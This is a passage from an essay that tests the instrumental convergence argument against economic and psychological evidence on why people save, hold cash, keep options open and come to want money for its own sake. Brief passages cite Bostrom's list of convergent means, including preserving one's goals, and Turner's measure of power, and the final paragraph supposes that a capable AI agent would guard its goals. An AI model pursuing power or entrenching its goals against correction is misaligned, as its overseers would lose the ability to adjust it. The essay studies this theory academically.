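Economists who responded to the study objected that wants grow with income. Someone content with $1 million today may want $5 million once they have it. They cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno went back to the same data, with 11,865 people, and reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that the earlier analyses relied on highly selective parts of it. The objection is still reasonable for the 33-country survey, because people may be bad at predicting what they would want if they were rich.

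### The gap between stated values and conduct

All of these findings depend on people reporting their motives accurately. People may understate how much they want authority and wealth, since hardly anyone admires a person who puts these above honesty.

Schwartz and Bardi defend their ratings with evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light do not rate values as more important than others do. This rules out a distortion in which some people exaggerate more than others, but not one that everyone shares. If every respondent rated power one point too low out of modesty, comparing respondents would not reveal it. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking makes this more of a worry, because if parents and leaders everywhere teach children that seeking power is bad, adults may have learned to say they want less power as well as to want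 less of it.

Adults, teachers and students gave power almost the same score, so the choice of participants seems to matter less for its ranking than for findings about status. Pick and colleagues used convenience samples that included students and paid online workers, with an average age of 24 in the first wave and 29 in the second. People at the start of a career may care about their standing more, or in a different way, than older people do. Schwartz and Bardi also concede that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit everyone, and the answers from six of their samples, including those from Fiji and Uganda, were less reliable. Surveys like these can reveal little about people who live outside markets and states, such as the foraging groups that stop their members from accumulating wealth.

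Schwartz and Bardi list studies in which people's values predicted their choice of medical specialty, their purchases, their votes, and whether they cooperated or competed. This is good evidence that people's answers about their values are meaningful. But because these studies compare people with one another, they show only that someone who rates power higher than her neighbours do is likely to behave differently from them. They do not show that she cares less about power than about everything she rated above it. Experiments that make people give something up for control are a better guide to how much they value it relative to other things.

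People's conduct can also be misleading about what they value. Most adults spend far more of their waking hours earning money than helping strangers, but this does not show that they are lying when they rate helpfulness above wealth, because people can spend most of the day on something they value only as a means. A surgeon who ranked wealth last may have worked for pay nearly every week of her adult life, and nobody could tell from her answers or her timesheets whether she did it for her children, out of habit, or because she liked to see her bank balance grow.

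## Saving, ready money and open options

People's savings are easier to interpret than the surgeon's timesheets, which didn't reveal why she wanted money. Economists have modeled how much a person would save if she cared only about what the money would buy later, and what would raise or lower that amount. If people save roughly as these models predict, that is evidence for the reason premise.

### Saving against an uncertain income

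Precautionary saving is the extra amount people save because they are unsure what they will earn or need. For example, a decorator named Ines earns 100 this month and has no other money. She plans only for this month and the next, earns no interest on savings and cares about both months equally. Her utility, the economist's measure of how well off she is by her own standards, is the logarithm of what she spends. One more unit of money is therefore worth 1/100 to her in a month when she spends 100, and twice that in a month when she spends 50.

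If Ines is certain to earn 100 next month as well, she has no reason to save, because the money is worth as much to her now as it will be then. Now suppose she will earn either 50 or 150, with equal chances. Her average income is the same, but an extra unit next month is worth 1/50 if work is scarce and 1/150 if it is plentiful, which averages 1/75. That is more than the 1/100 it is worth today, so she should save until a further unit would be worth the same in both months. The right amount, s, solves this equation:

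1/(100 − s) = ½ × [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

The answer is about 11.2. Ines spends 88.8 this month, and next month she spends either 61.2 or 161.2.

The equation doesn't include what Ines will buy, so she should save the same amount whether she wants violin lessons or a new chapel, as long as her utility has this shape. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, explained how much the shape matters.

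Disliking risk is not enough to make someone save against it. Suppose Ines's neighbour has quadratic utility, so the worth of an extra unit falls at a constant rate as he spends more. It might be 0.75 when he spends 50, 0.5 when he spends 100 and 0.25 when he spends 150. He would pay to avoid an even gamble between 50 and 150. But with the gamble, an extra unit next month is worth 0.5 on average, the same as if he were sure to have 100, so the gamble gives him no reason to save more. For Ines, the worth of an extra unit climbs steeply as she gets poorer and falls only gently as she gets richer, which means her utility has a positive third derivative.

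Economists had known about this condition for about twenty years. Kimball added a measure of its strength, which he named prudence. A person's prudence is the third derivative of utility divided by the second, with the sign reversed. He chose the word to suggest a tendency to prepare for uncertainty, whereas risk aversion is how much a person dislikes uncertainty. He showed that a small risk affects today's spending about as much as a certain loss equal to prudence times half the variance of the risk.

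With logarithmic utility, prudence is 2 divided by the amount spent. Ines will spend 111.2 on average next month, and the variance of her income is 2,500, so the formula gives 2/111.2 × 1,250, or about 22.5. If she were sure to lose 22.5 and spread the loss over both months, she would cut this month's spending by 11.2, which is what she saves. (The formula is usually an approximation, but with logarithmic utility and two equally likely incomes it is exact.)

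Money is useful to both Ines and her neighbour, but only Ines wants to save more when the future becomes uncertain. So even the clearest reason for seeking something useful for many goals depends partly on the agent's preferences.

### Why people hold ready money

Ines could keep her 11.2 in a bond, which would normally pay interest, or in cash, which would not. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes gave several reasons for holding cash. He called the general desire to hold it instead of assets that earn a return "liquidity preference".

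People hold cash between receiving income and spending it, and businesses hold it to pay suppliers before their customers pay them. People also keep cash as a precaution, in case of a sudden expense or an unexpected bargain. Some hold it as speculation, because they expect interest rates to rise, which would lower bond prices. Keynes calculated that a long-term bond paying 4% a year stops being worth holding instead of cash if the long-term interest rate is likely to rise by more than 0.16 percentage points in a year. At 2%, a rise of only 0.04 points is enough, so cash becomes more attractive as rates fall.

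Keynes expected the first two of these motives to weaken if people could borrow cheaply and reliably, because someone with a dependable overdraft has little need for idle cash. He also expected people to hold less cash if it meant giving up a profitable investment. We should expect a planner to behave this way, but Keynes based these claims on what would make sense and did not test them.

He also pointed out that money held for all these reasons forms a single pool. A woman with 500 in the bank need not decide which part is for the dentist and which is for a cheap sofa, since the same sum can be mainly for one and secondarily for the other. This is possible because money is fungible, meaning any unit can replace any other, although many households label their budgets as if it were not. A sum of money can serve more plans at once than a stock of firewood could.

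Keynes listed eight motives for saving. They include providing for old age and building a reserve, but also avarice, a reluctance to spend as such, which is not a means to anything. He thought the strength of all eight varied enormously with a society's institutions, education, religion and distribution of wealth. If so, how much people save depends partly on the society they live in, which weakens the generality premise.

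In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) asked why anyone "outside a lunatic asylum" would store wealth as money, which earns nothing. He answered that we hold money partly on reasonable and partly on instinctive grounds, because we distrust our own calculations about the future. This is consistent with both planning and an evolved drive, since either a reasoned or an instinctive distrust of the future could lead people to hold money.

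### Saving up to a target

Ines needs to save for only one month, but people with decades ahead of them need some way to decide when a reserve is big enough. The American economist Christopher Carroll proposed an answer in *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis*. He assumed that people face serious uncertainty about their income and are also impatient, so they would rather spend now than later. Caution leads them to save until they reach a target amount, which serves as a buffer against bad years, and impatience leads them to spend when they have more than that.

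In *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (2008), Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri simulated 1,000 consumers with a 0.5% chance of earning nothing in any period. The consumers' targets for savings plus the current period's income ranged from about 1.2 to 1.45 times their normal income. If a period is a year, they wanted between two and five months' pay in reserve, and the more patient consumers wanted more.

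According to Carroll (1992), this model implies that people should spend and save quite differently when they think their chance of losing their job has changed. Changes in interest rates should have almost no effect on saving, whereas standard models predict that higher rates will make people save much more. Carroll presented a variety of evidence from the wider economy that supported the model, along with some that appeared to show a limitation.

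Jappelli and colleagues objected that nobody had tested the target directly. The Bank of Italy's 2002 and 2004 surveys, each covering about 8,000 households, had asked people how much they needed to save for emergencies. Jappelli and colleagues treated the answers as targets and checked whether people with more than their target were spending the excess. Their measure was roughly the extra amount that households spent for each extra euro above their target. In realistic versions of the model, it was usually between 0.5 and 0.6, and was unlikely to be below 0.4 or above 0.8. The Italian data did not fit the model, even for the groups that Jappelli and colleagues had thought most likely to save this way.

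This is good evidence against the idea that people save up to an emergency target and then stop. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that people save as a means, because emergencies are only one of the things they save for. Jappelli and colleagues found that young Italian households behaved as if caution counted for more, relative to impatience, than the model assumes. Such people also start saving for retirement while they are young. Since the savings form a single pool, as Keynes said, a couple with enough money for a broken boiler may still have good reason to add to it. (Whether people spend their savings once they are old is a separate puzzle.)

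Evidence on the size of precautionary savings is also mixed. Jappelli and colleagues cite some studies in which these savings are a small part of people's wealth and others in which a riskier income has a large effect on saving. They add that even a large effect would not prove that people have a savings target, because prudent people saving for retirement would also respond to risk.

### Wanting a longer menu

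Besides being unsure what she will earn, Ines may be unsure what she will want, which would give her another reason to keep money available. Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to choose later, beyond the value of any one choice.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He considered people who think a menu is at least as good as any shorter menu it contains, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He also needed a consistency condition: if adding a dish to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same dish to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either. Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses between menus as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. The value she gives to a menu A is:

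V(A) = the sum, over her possible future tastes, of the worth of the best item on A given that taste

Suppose Ines is booking dinner for next week, when she may feel either cold or warm. If she feels cold, soup will be worth 3 to her and salad 1. If she feels warm, soup will be worth 0 and salad 2.

| Menu | Best item if she feels cold | Best item if she feels warm | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
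| Soup only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Salad only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Soup and salad | 3 | 2 | 5 |

She should choose the restaurant that serves both, even though she will order only one. If she knew she would be cold, the longer menu would be worth 3, the same as soup alone.

Ines has a reason to want the means (a longer menu) before she knows the goal it will serve, which is a small-scale example of the instrumental convergence thesis. Having more money is like having a longer menu, because anything she could buy with 50 she could also buy with 100. Keynes included a similar motive, "Independence", in his list of motives for saving. Some people save to enjoy the power to do things "without a clear idea or definite intention of specific action".

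Kreps's mathematics is also close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, except that they averaged over many possible goals and he adds up over one person's possible tastes. So if Ines doesn't know what she will want, she has much the same reason to expect more options to help her as an observer who doesn't know what she wants.

Kreps's theorem has two limits when applied to real people. It concerns only their choices, so a person who likes having options but has never thought about her future tastes might satisfy all its conditions. Even when someone does think about her future tastes, we can't tell from her choices which ones she has in mind. For example, Ines might expect three possible moods, in which soup and salad are worth 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The soup menu, the salad menu and the menu with both would still be worth 3, 3 and 5.

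Later economists have narrowed both gaps. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose between a richer range of menus and showed that their choices then reveal an essentially unique set of possible tastes. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, worked out when a person's choice of menu matches what she later picks from it, so that she has correctly anticipated her own choices. If Ines always insists on a menu with salad but always orders soup, she is either planning badly or likes having a choice for its own sake. Comparing the two choices could be a useful test of the reason premise, though Ahn and Sarver's paper is theoretical.

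Longer menus are also free in Kreps's theorem, so it doesn't imply that a person should keep her options open when that means giving up something, such as interest.

### Households with almost no reserve

Many people have hardly any ready money, which is surprising if it is so useful. *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (Kaplan, Violante and Weidner, 2014) uses household surveys from the United States, Canada, Australia and five European countries to study one such group. These households have little or nothing in cash or bank accounts, but they own sizeable assets that are costly to sell or draw on, such as homes and retirement accounts. According to a summary on the Brookings Institution's website, they spend all their disposable income in every period, much as poor households without savings do.

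Recent American figures suggest that a shortage of ready money is still common. The US Federal Reserve (2026) found that 63% of adults would use cash or its equivalent to cover an unexpected expense of $400. That was the same as a year earlier but below the peak of 68% in 2021, according to American Banker's *Fed survey*. Some of the other 37% may also have savings, since the question was about how people would pay, and someone might prefer to borrow and leave her savings alone.

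A good planner could choose to keep no cash reserve. Suppose a couple can either keep 5,000 in the bank, where it earns nothing, or use it to pay down a mortgage that charges 5% a year. Paying down the mortgage saves them 250 a year. If they have an emergency one year in ten, and having no cash then costs them an extra 1,000 in bank charges and rushed sales, the average cost is 100 a year. They should probably pay down the mortgage, unless they are very worried about a bad year. If emergencies came one year in three, the average cost would be about 333 a year, and they should keep the cash.

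Poverty can have the same effect. If Ines earned only 50 this month and still expected either 50 or 150 next month, her best choice by the same equation would be to borrow about 11, even though she is as prudent as before. If nobody would lend to her, she would save nothing.

Some people without savings are presumably just bad at planning, and surveys of what people own can't show how many. But the other cases make an empty bank account weak evidence against the idea that people want money as a means. These cases are better evidence for Thorstad's point that the pursuit claim does not follow from the usefulness claim. Ready money would help the couple in an emergency, but they have good reason not to hold it.

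### Savings under lock and key

Some people choose to restrict access to their own money, which is harder to explain. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account that restricts withdrawals. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, and a month later offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) accepted. In Kreps's terms, those who accepted preferred a shorter menu, which his first condition rules out.

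A planner could still make the same choice if she expected to be tempted. Suppose Rosa is saving for her son's school fees, which are worth 10 to her, and an upcoming village feast is worth 4. If her money is locked away until the fees are due, she will pay them. If it isn't, she thinks there is an even chance that she will spend it on the feast, so an unlocked account is worth only 7 to her on average. The locked account is better even though it lets her do less. It also gives her an honest excuse if a cousin asks for a loan. Dekel and colleagues' model allows for people like Rosa, who want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others.

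Bostrom's list of convergent means includes preserving one's current goals, and Rosa is doing this on a small scale. She gives up easy access to money, another generic means, so that her later self will do what she wants now. So generic means can conflict with one another.

About seven in ten people turned the account down. They may have wanted to be able to use their money, or the offer may not have seemed worth the trouble. Those who accepted were still saving, so their choice is evidence against the idea that people always want more options, but not against the idea that people want money.

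People who restrict their own access to savings do not always do it well. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later trial in the Philippines in which customers agreed to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. The account greatly increased bank savings on average, but it did not work for everybody. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that studies policies against poverty, reviewed twelve randomized trials of such products and concluded that no single design suits everyone. A locked account makes sense for a planner only if she can predict her own lapses and emergencies reasonably well.

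### Paying to keep useless options

The behaviour that a planner would find hardest to justify comes from a laboratory game. In Shin and Ariely's *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), people earned money by clicking inside virtual rooms, which they entered through three doors. They had a limited number of clicks, and changing rooms used one up. All three doors stayed open for some players, but for others a door shrank each time they clicked elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks.

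When doors threatened to disappear, players spent more effort and money on keeping them open, even if the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They gave up more than they could expect to gain. According to an article on Dan Ariely's website, their earnings fell by 15%. They kept doing this even when they had to pay a cash fee to switch.

Some switching makes sense because players had to try the rooms to find out which paid best. But the players whose doors stayed open had to learn this too. Once a player knows which room pays best, the other two have no value under Kreps's formula, because the best item on the menu is the same with or without them, so a planner would let them go.

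Shin's doctoral thesis, *Three essays in marketing*, describes the last of the four experiments as initial evidence that players were showing a type of loss aversion (minding a loss more than one would enjoy gaining the same thing), not a desire for flexibility. If this interpretation is right, these players fail the test of whether people stop seeking a means once it is useless to them, because they wanted to avoid losing an option whether or not they would ever use it.

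That counts against the reason premise, because some of what looks like sensible flexibility in ordinary life may have the same cause, though it is hard to say how much. People outside a laboratory seldom know which of their options will turn out best, so a habit of keeping options open probably harms them less than it harmed these players, and it may often help.

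## Money kept in separate pots, and money wanted for itself

The players paid to keep useless doors open, and people don't always handle money sensibly either, though it is fungible and so should be easier to handle. They often care whether it came from their wages or a birthday card, and they sometimes keep earning after they have no use for more. Someone who wanted money only for what it buys would do neither.

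Keeping money in separate pots is compatible with the reason premise, the claim that people seek money because it serves their varied goals. Someone who keeps holiday money apart from rent still wants both for something, though each sum becomes less flexible. People who simply like having money don't fit the premise, because they no longer want it as a means to something else.

### The lost ticket

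The economist Richard Thaler called people's habit of sorting money into categories and judging each purchase against its own category "mental accounting". His *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985) sets out the idea and also covers how households budget and the pleasure people take in a bargain as such. According to *The role of mental accounting in everyday economic decision making*, which draws on Thaler's later work, people treat money differently depending on where it came from and how they plan to use it. For example, they are more likely to spend a small inheritance and invest a large one.

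In the standard illustration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a $10 play. Collins's *Mental accounting* reports that 46% would buy another ticket if they had lost theirs on the way, while 88% would still buy one if they had lost a $10 bill instead. Either way they are $10 worse off and have to decide whether the play is worth another $10. So for about four people in ten, the decision seems to depend on what they lost.

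According to the World Economic Forum's *This classic thought experiment explains the strange decisions you make with money* (2016), Thaler's explanation is that people paid for the ticket from a mental account for entertainment. Buying a second ticket from that account feels extravagant, but the lost bill belonged to a different account. Most people are barely aware of keeping such accounts.

### Petrol money and food money

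The theatre was imaginary and the sums were small, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about how people manage household money. Hastings and Shapiro's *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013) tested the same idea on real petrol purchases that a large American grocery chain recorded between January 2006 and March 2009, according to Farm and Dairy's *Study on gas prices*.

Suppose a household buys 60 gallons of petrol a month, and regular costs $3.00 a gallon and premium $3.20. Premium costs the household $12 a month more than regular. If both prices rise by a dollar, the household has $60 a month less for everything else, but premium still costs only $12 more. The only good reason to switch to regular is that the household is now poorer. So if it would have kept buying premium after a $60 cut in monthly pay, it should keep buying it now.

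Hastings and Shapiro found that drivers switched to cheaper grades far more than this. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the rise in petrol prices in 2008 would have had to cut household incomes by almost $100,000 to explain the switching. In a recession with cheap petrol, a household might keep buying premium although it had less money. The result is more puzzling because, according to the paper's online appendix, the price gap between premium and regular tended to narrow when prices rose, which should have made premium slightly more attractive. But this pattern is an average across households. Only 59% of them bought regular more often when it cost more, and chance alone would probably produce about half.

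People also seem to move money between mental accounts. Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices*, studied the sharp fall in petrol prices in 2014 and estimated that people spend about one extra dollar for each dollar of unexpected, permanent increase in their income. So when petrol gets cheaper, households seem to spend the savings on other things, even if some of them switch to premium petrol.

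Food benefits involve larger sums and poorer people. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income American households money on a card that they can use only for groceries. A family might spend $500 a month on food, $200 of it from benefits and $300 in cash. If its benefits rise by $100, it can buy the same food with $300 in benefits and $200 in cash and do as it likes with the remaining $100, so the extra benefits are as good as cash to this family.

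Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested whether families treat money as fungible, using more than six years of detailed records from a chain of shops and administrative data from the state of Rhode Island. Households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of benefits on food, but much less of each extra dollar of cash, even when their benefits did not cover all their food. They concluded that these households do not treat money as fungible, and that a model with mental accounting can match their behavior.

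An analysis of the extra benefits families received during the COVID-19 pandemic, summarized by Digital Government Hub in *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, also put the figure at roughly 50 cents. Since families could use the extra dollar for groceries they were already buying and free up their own cash, the remaining 40 or 50 cents presumably went to other things or into savings. So the label on the money strongly influenced how these families spent it but did not fully determine it.

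### Money that people will not use

Some restrictions on money have more to do with other people than with budgets. The American sociologist Viviana Zelizer has argued that people earmark money, spending it differently according to its source and what it means to them. *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), a long review by the psychologists Lea and Webley of why people want money, summarizes her view that money keeps a meaning beyond the transaction in which someone obtained it, and that people work to keep some kinds of exchange apart from others. Her examples include sex and bonuses from employers.

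Lea and Webley also report, from their own and others' research, that young adults in Britain did not think money a suitable present for their mothers, and that a person who gives money at Christmas should normally be older or of higher standing than the recipient. People are also reluctant to pay a neighbour for a favour. A book token is often more acceptable than cash, even though it has an exact cash value and can be spent on fewer things. These rules vary, and in Ghana giving money can be a sign of respect.

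Someone who gives his mother a scarf instead of $40 in cash may understand money well. He wants her to feel loved, and in his society cash would spoil that. So his choice does not count against the reason premise, but it does limit the usefulness claim, because giving money can defeat common goals such as showing affection or gratitude. Money still helps with these goals indirectly, since he needs it to buy the scarf.

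### How much a budget's usefulness explains

The usual defence of mental accounts is that they help people with limited attention or willpower. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) develops the argument about attention by considering someone who finds it hard to keep track of her changing tastes, opportunities and prices. She will often simplify her choices by attending to only a few important considerations. For example, she may set a budget for products that can easily replace one another, such as different kinds of entertainment. Since a film can replace a concert, it matters that she picks the better one this week, but she probably loses little by keeping her total spending on entertainment fixed.

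A budget saves thinking about each purchase, which explains why a sensible person might have one for entertainment, and even why she might refuse to replace a lost theatre ticket. If she allows herself one play a month, she has already spent this month's allowance. But saving thought doesn't fully excuse her refusal, because deciding whether to buy another ticket takes very little thought.

The petrol results fit the defence better. For a driver who notices hardly any difference between the grades, changing to regular when prices rise is a crude way to save money, but it does almost no harm. A rule that goes wrong only when mistakes do little harm may be a good one. Food benefits are harder to explain this way, because the sums matter to a poor family and the same decision comes round every month. A mother might instead think that money given for food ought to go on food, or use the label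 to protect her children's meals from other expenses. We can't tell from the purchase records which reason, if any, she had.

The other half of the defence concerns willpower. One of the replies printed with Lea and Webley's article argues that people set up separate accounts because temptation makes them forget what else their money could do. Its evidence includes an experiment with German students who smoked. After a long lecture in which the students could not smoke, the researchers gave them all coffee, which makes smokers want a cigarette, but encouraged only half to go outside and smoke. The students could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others, and the draw was a week later.

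Students who were craving a cigarette were slightly keener on the raffle for cigarettes than those who had just smoked. But they rarely bought tickets to win cash, while students who had just smoked bought them fairly often. Cash would have bought the same cigarettes, so someone who saw money purely as a general means should have wanted it about as much as the cigarettes. A craving seems to make people less aware of money's uses, even for buying what they crave. If so, a jar marked "school fees" works like the locked savings account that some Filipino customers chose, except that only habit stops people from opening the jar.

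On this evidence, most separate pots seem compatible with wanting money as a means. They are what we might expect from people who plan but also tire, get distracted and know their own weaknesses. This doesn't explain every case, and it is hard to tell how many it leaves out. Some people, for example, refuse a ticket they would enjoy merely because of what they lost. But even these people are misjudging what their money can do for them, not wanting it for its own sake.

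### How a means becomes an end

The surgeon who liked to see her bank balance grow is a different case. She may have saved first to repay the cost of her training, then to buy a house, and then because she enjoyed saving. John Stuart Mill described this kind of change in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, since its whole worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire may keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

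Mill explained the love of money by association. People who keep finding that money brings them what they want come to take pleasure in money itself. He thought much the same of power and fame, although these, unlike money, seem to give some pleasure directly. Their strongest attraction, in his view, was still the enormous help they give in satisfying other wishes. Mill did not regard the change as a mistake, and thought money became part of such a person's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. He mainly wanted to show that people can come to love virtue for its own sake in a similar way.

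The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), as Lea and Webley report, that money is not normally a purpose in itself, but that people come to desire it for itself because they can use it in endlessly many ways. His extreme case was the miser, who puts money at the centre of life and all other goods at its edge. Simmel thought that explaining the miser's enjoyment by the things his money could buy would get it backwards. His account makes it harder to cite the love of money as evidence of planning, because the generality that makes money a good means also makes people stop treating it as one.

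In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport called the general phenomenon functional autonomy. He meant that a motive can grow out of earlier motives and then become independent of them. If the surgeon's pleasure in her balance is autonomous, paying off the house would not end it.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed a mechanism that requires no reasoning, in which something repeatedly paired with a reward becomes rewarding itself. Money is paired with food, warmth, company and much else, so its appeal stops depending on whether a person lacks any particular one of them. Someone who has just eaten loses interest in a sandwich but still wants a ten-pound note.

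Money used to serve the surgeon's other goals, and during her own life it became a final goal. Her desire for it fits none of the three senses of "instrumental" that apply to Marta's friendship with Paul. She has not chosen money for a further purpose, and it may no longer be useful to her. Her desire is also not an evolved drive, at least not directly, because money is only about 3,000 years old, which Lea and Webley consider too short a time for significant genetic adaptation to it.

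### Points, chocolate and knowing when to stop

Laboratory experiments can separate money from what it buys more cleanly than ordinary life does. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a medium, a token such as points or money that people receive immediately for their effort and that has no value except that they can trade it for something they want. In one of their experiments, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, some students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. A student who prefers vanilla should do the shorter job. But if the jobs instead earn 50 and 80 points, which buy the same two flavours, the longer job looks better, even though she will end up with ice cream she likes less.

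Hsee and colleagues found several ways in which introducing a medium, such as points, can change which option people choose. Points can make a poor option look advantageous, as in the ice cream example. They can also make an uncertain reward look certain, because a worker is sure to receive the points even if they only buy a chance of a prize. And they can hide diminishing returns. If 10 points buy a good dinner, 20 a slightly better one and 30 one that is hardly any better than that, a worker who thinks about dinners may stop after earning 10, while one who thinks about points will feel that the third batch of 10 is worth as much as the first.

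These students had only just heard of the points, so they presumably did not want them for their own sake. More likely, they used points as a rough measure of what they would get and failed to look past the measure. This looks like wanting money for its own sake, and it may lead a person to take the same badly chosen job. But someone relying on a bad measure should change her mind when a friend points out what she will really receive, whereas someone who wants the money itself has no reason to.

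Outside a laboratory it is hard to prove that a person has earned too much, since she may be saving for retirement, emergencies or her heirs. Hsee and his colleagues therefore designed an experiment that removed these reasons, as Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* explains. In *Overearning* (2013), they report that people still earned more than they could use.

Participants earned pieces of chocolate by listening to a harsh noise, and some earned them at a higher rate than others. According to HuffPost, the high earners collected 10.74 chocolates on average, nearly three times the 3.75 they had predicted they could eat. They ate 4.26 and left about 60% of what they had earned.

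The low earners listened to the noise for about as long as the high earners, and earned fewer chocolates than they thought they could eat. A planner who wanted four chocolates would stop sooner if each one took less noise. These participants barely adjusted their effort to how much noise each chocolate took, so the high earners worked too long for their purposes and the low earners possibly not long enough. Hsee and colleagues use the term "mindless accumulation" for this tendency to work until one feels tired instead of until one has enough. It left the high earners somewhat less happy.

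A habit of working until tired explains how both groups behaved. That habit would serve people reasonably well when pay is too low for them to earn too much, but badly once pay rises. HuffPost takes the results to suggest an instinct to earn more than we can consume, but this goes beyond the evidence, since such an instinct should have made the low earners work longer too.

Overearning fails one test of planning, which is whether people stop when more is not worth what they give up for it. It also seems to conflict with the survey in which most people, asked about their ideal lives, named a limited sum of money. Perhaps people can say roughly how much is enough but don't notice when they pass it. However, the experiment was short and used sweets, which people don't need to save for old age. It shows that people can earn too much when nothing reminds them to stop, but not how many people with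 jobs and mortgages do so.

### Tool or drug

Lea and Webley tried to bring findings of this kind under one explanation. They call the ordinary view the Tool Theory, on which people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for things they already want. They keep this view but think it leaves too much out, so they add the Drug Theory, on which money also acts directly on motives that exist for other reasons, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar. A "drug" in their sense is any motivator that works in this way without delivering the benefit that made the original motive useful. They suggest, more tentatively, that money acts on human tendencies to trade and to play with objects.

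Experiments show fairly convincingly that money is a strong incentive. In a 1953 experiment, patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could, which was about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and in some cases hypnosis, they managed about 75 seconds. When the experimenter showed them a $5 bill and promised it to anyone who beat their own record, they averaged 110 seconds. But five dollars bought a good deal in 1953, so we would expect this result whether people want money for itself or for what it can buy.

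Lea and Webley also cite mistakes about money. Children tend to overestimate the size of coins. During inflation, many people focus on how many pounds they receive instead of what the pounds will buy, so a 3% raise can please them in a year when prices rise by 5%. People also resist new forms of money, as Britons did when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983. Lea and Webley argue that a pure tool would not have such effects, but it isn't clear why it wouldn't. Someone who misreads a tape measure still wants it for measuring, and someone who overvalues a 3% raise may want the money only for what it will buy.

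Their best evidence comes from a study that scanned people's brains while offering them immediate or delayed rewards. Immediate money activated areas that scientists associate with immediate reward, even though the "money" was credit for an online bookshop and participants had to wait days for anything they could use. If they had valued the credit purely for the books, their brain response should have resembled the response to a delayed reward. This suggests that receiving money is itself pleasant, as Mill thought it could become, but it does not show that anybody wanted the money for that pleasure.

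The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett object that the distinction between tool and drug makes too many things count as drugs. People usually have sex for pleasure and not to reproduce, and much eating in rich societies has little to do with nutrition, so both would qualify. They think the case for calling money a drug would be stronger if many people hoarded money just to have it, and not for security or status, but they consider such miserliness extremely rare. This objection matters most for the reason premise, because if nearly everyone who accumulates money has some further purpose, misers are rare exceptions. Ross and Spurrett complain that Lea and Webley cite no figures on how common misers are, but give none themselves.

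Several other critics accept that people want money beyond its usefulness but dispute the explanation. Russell Belk, who studies consumers, thinks people learn to want money through social rituals, as they learn manners. Lea and Webley reply that if so, people should care about money and manners to a similar degree, but people care much more about money. They add that societies almost always adopt money when they encounter it, and that they know of none that gave it up. They think this suggests that money suits something enduring in human nature, since people adopt equally useful things, such as better health practices, far less readily. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Tool Theory, because money is useful from the first purchase, while a change of diet may take years to help.

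The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that money's usefulness and the pleasure of winning it depend on each other. People enjoy winning things that are hard to get, he says, and money makes an excellent prize because everyone needs it. He mentions acquaintances who feel tempted to drive so far for cheaper petrol that the trip costs more than it saves, because finding it feels like winning. They would not play this game if it did not appear to save them money, so the game depends on money's usefulness even when playing it loses them money.

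Sanabria (2006), in *Tools, drugs, and signals in the road from evolution to money*, argues that conditioning, the kind of learning Skinner described, links evolution to money more clearly than any appeal to instinct. In another reply, Paul Romanowich and two colleagues also rely on conditioning, and they point out that conditioned attractions normally fade when the reward stops coming. They reproduce a photograph of a German woman in 1923 burning banknotes as kindling after inflation had made them worthless.

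The philosopher Adrian Walsh (2006) raises a different difficulty in *Money motives, moral philosophy, and biological explanations*. If people want money only because it is useful, like a tool, or because it creates an illusion, like a drug, then nobody could reasonably value money for itself. Mill's example of music shows why that conclusion may be too hasty. Someone can take something up for some other reason and learn to love it without being under an illusion about it.

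### Why people began to want money, and why they want it now

The reason premise could mean that people came to want money because it served their goals, or that they want it now because it still does. For the surgeon who saved for a house and then kept saving for pleasure, the first is true and the second is false. Evidence that she once saved for a purpose therefore does not show that she still does, and we cannot conclude from her present love of saving that usefulness played no part in how she came to want money.

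If many people are like the surgeon, the human evidence still gives some support to the usefulness claim. Mill, Simmel and Skinner all think people come to love money because it keeps proving useful, which would be unlikely to happen if it seldom helped. The evidence gives less support to the argument's generality premise, that planning ability as such leads people to pursue generic means. The surgeon now pursues money because human beings can become attached to things that have been useful to them, and an agent that planned equally well might not share this trait. If it preserved its final goals, as Bostrom expects of capable agents, it would try not to acquire a love of money, since that would compete with its original goals.

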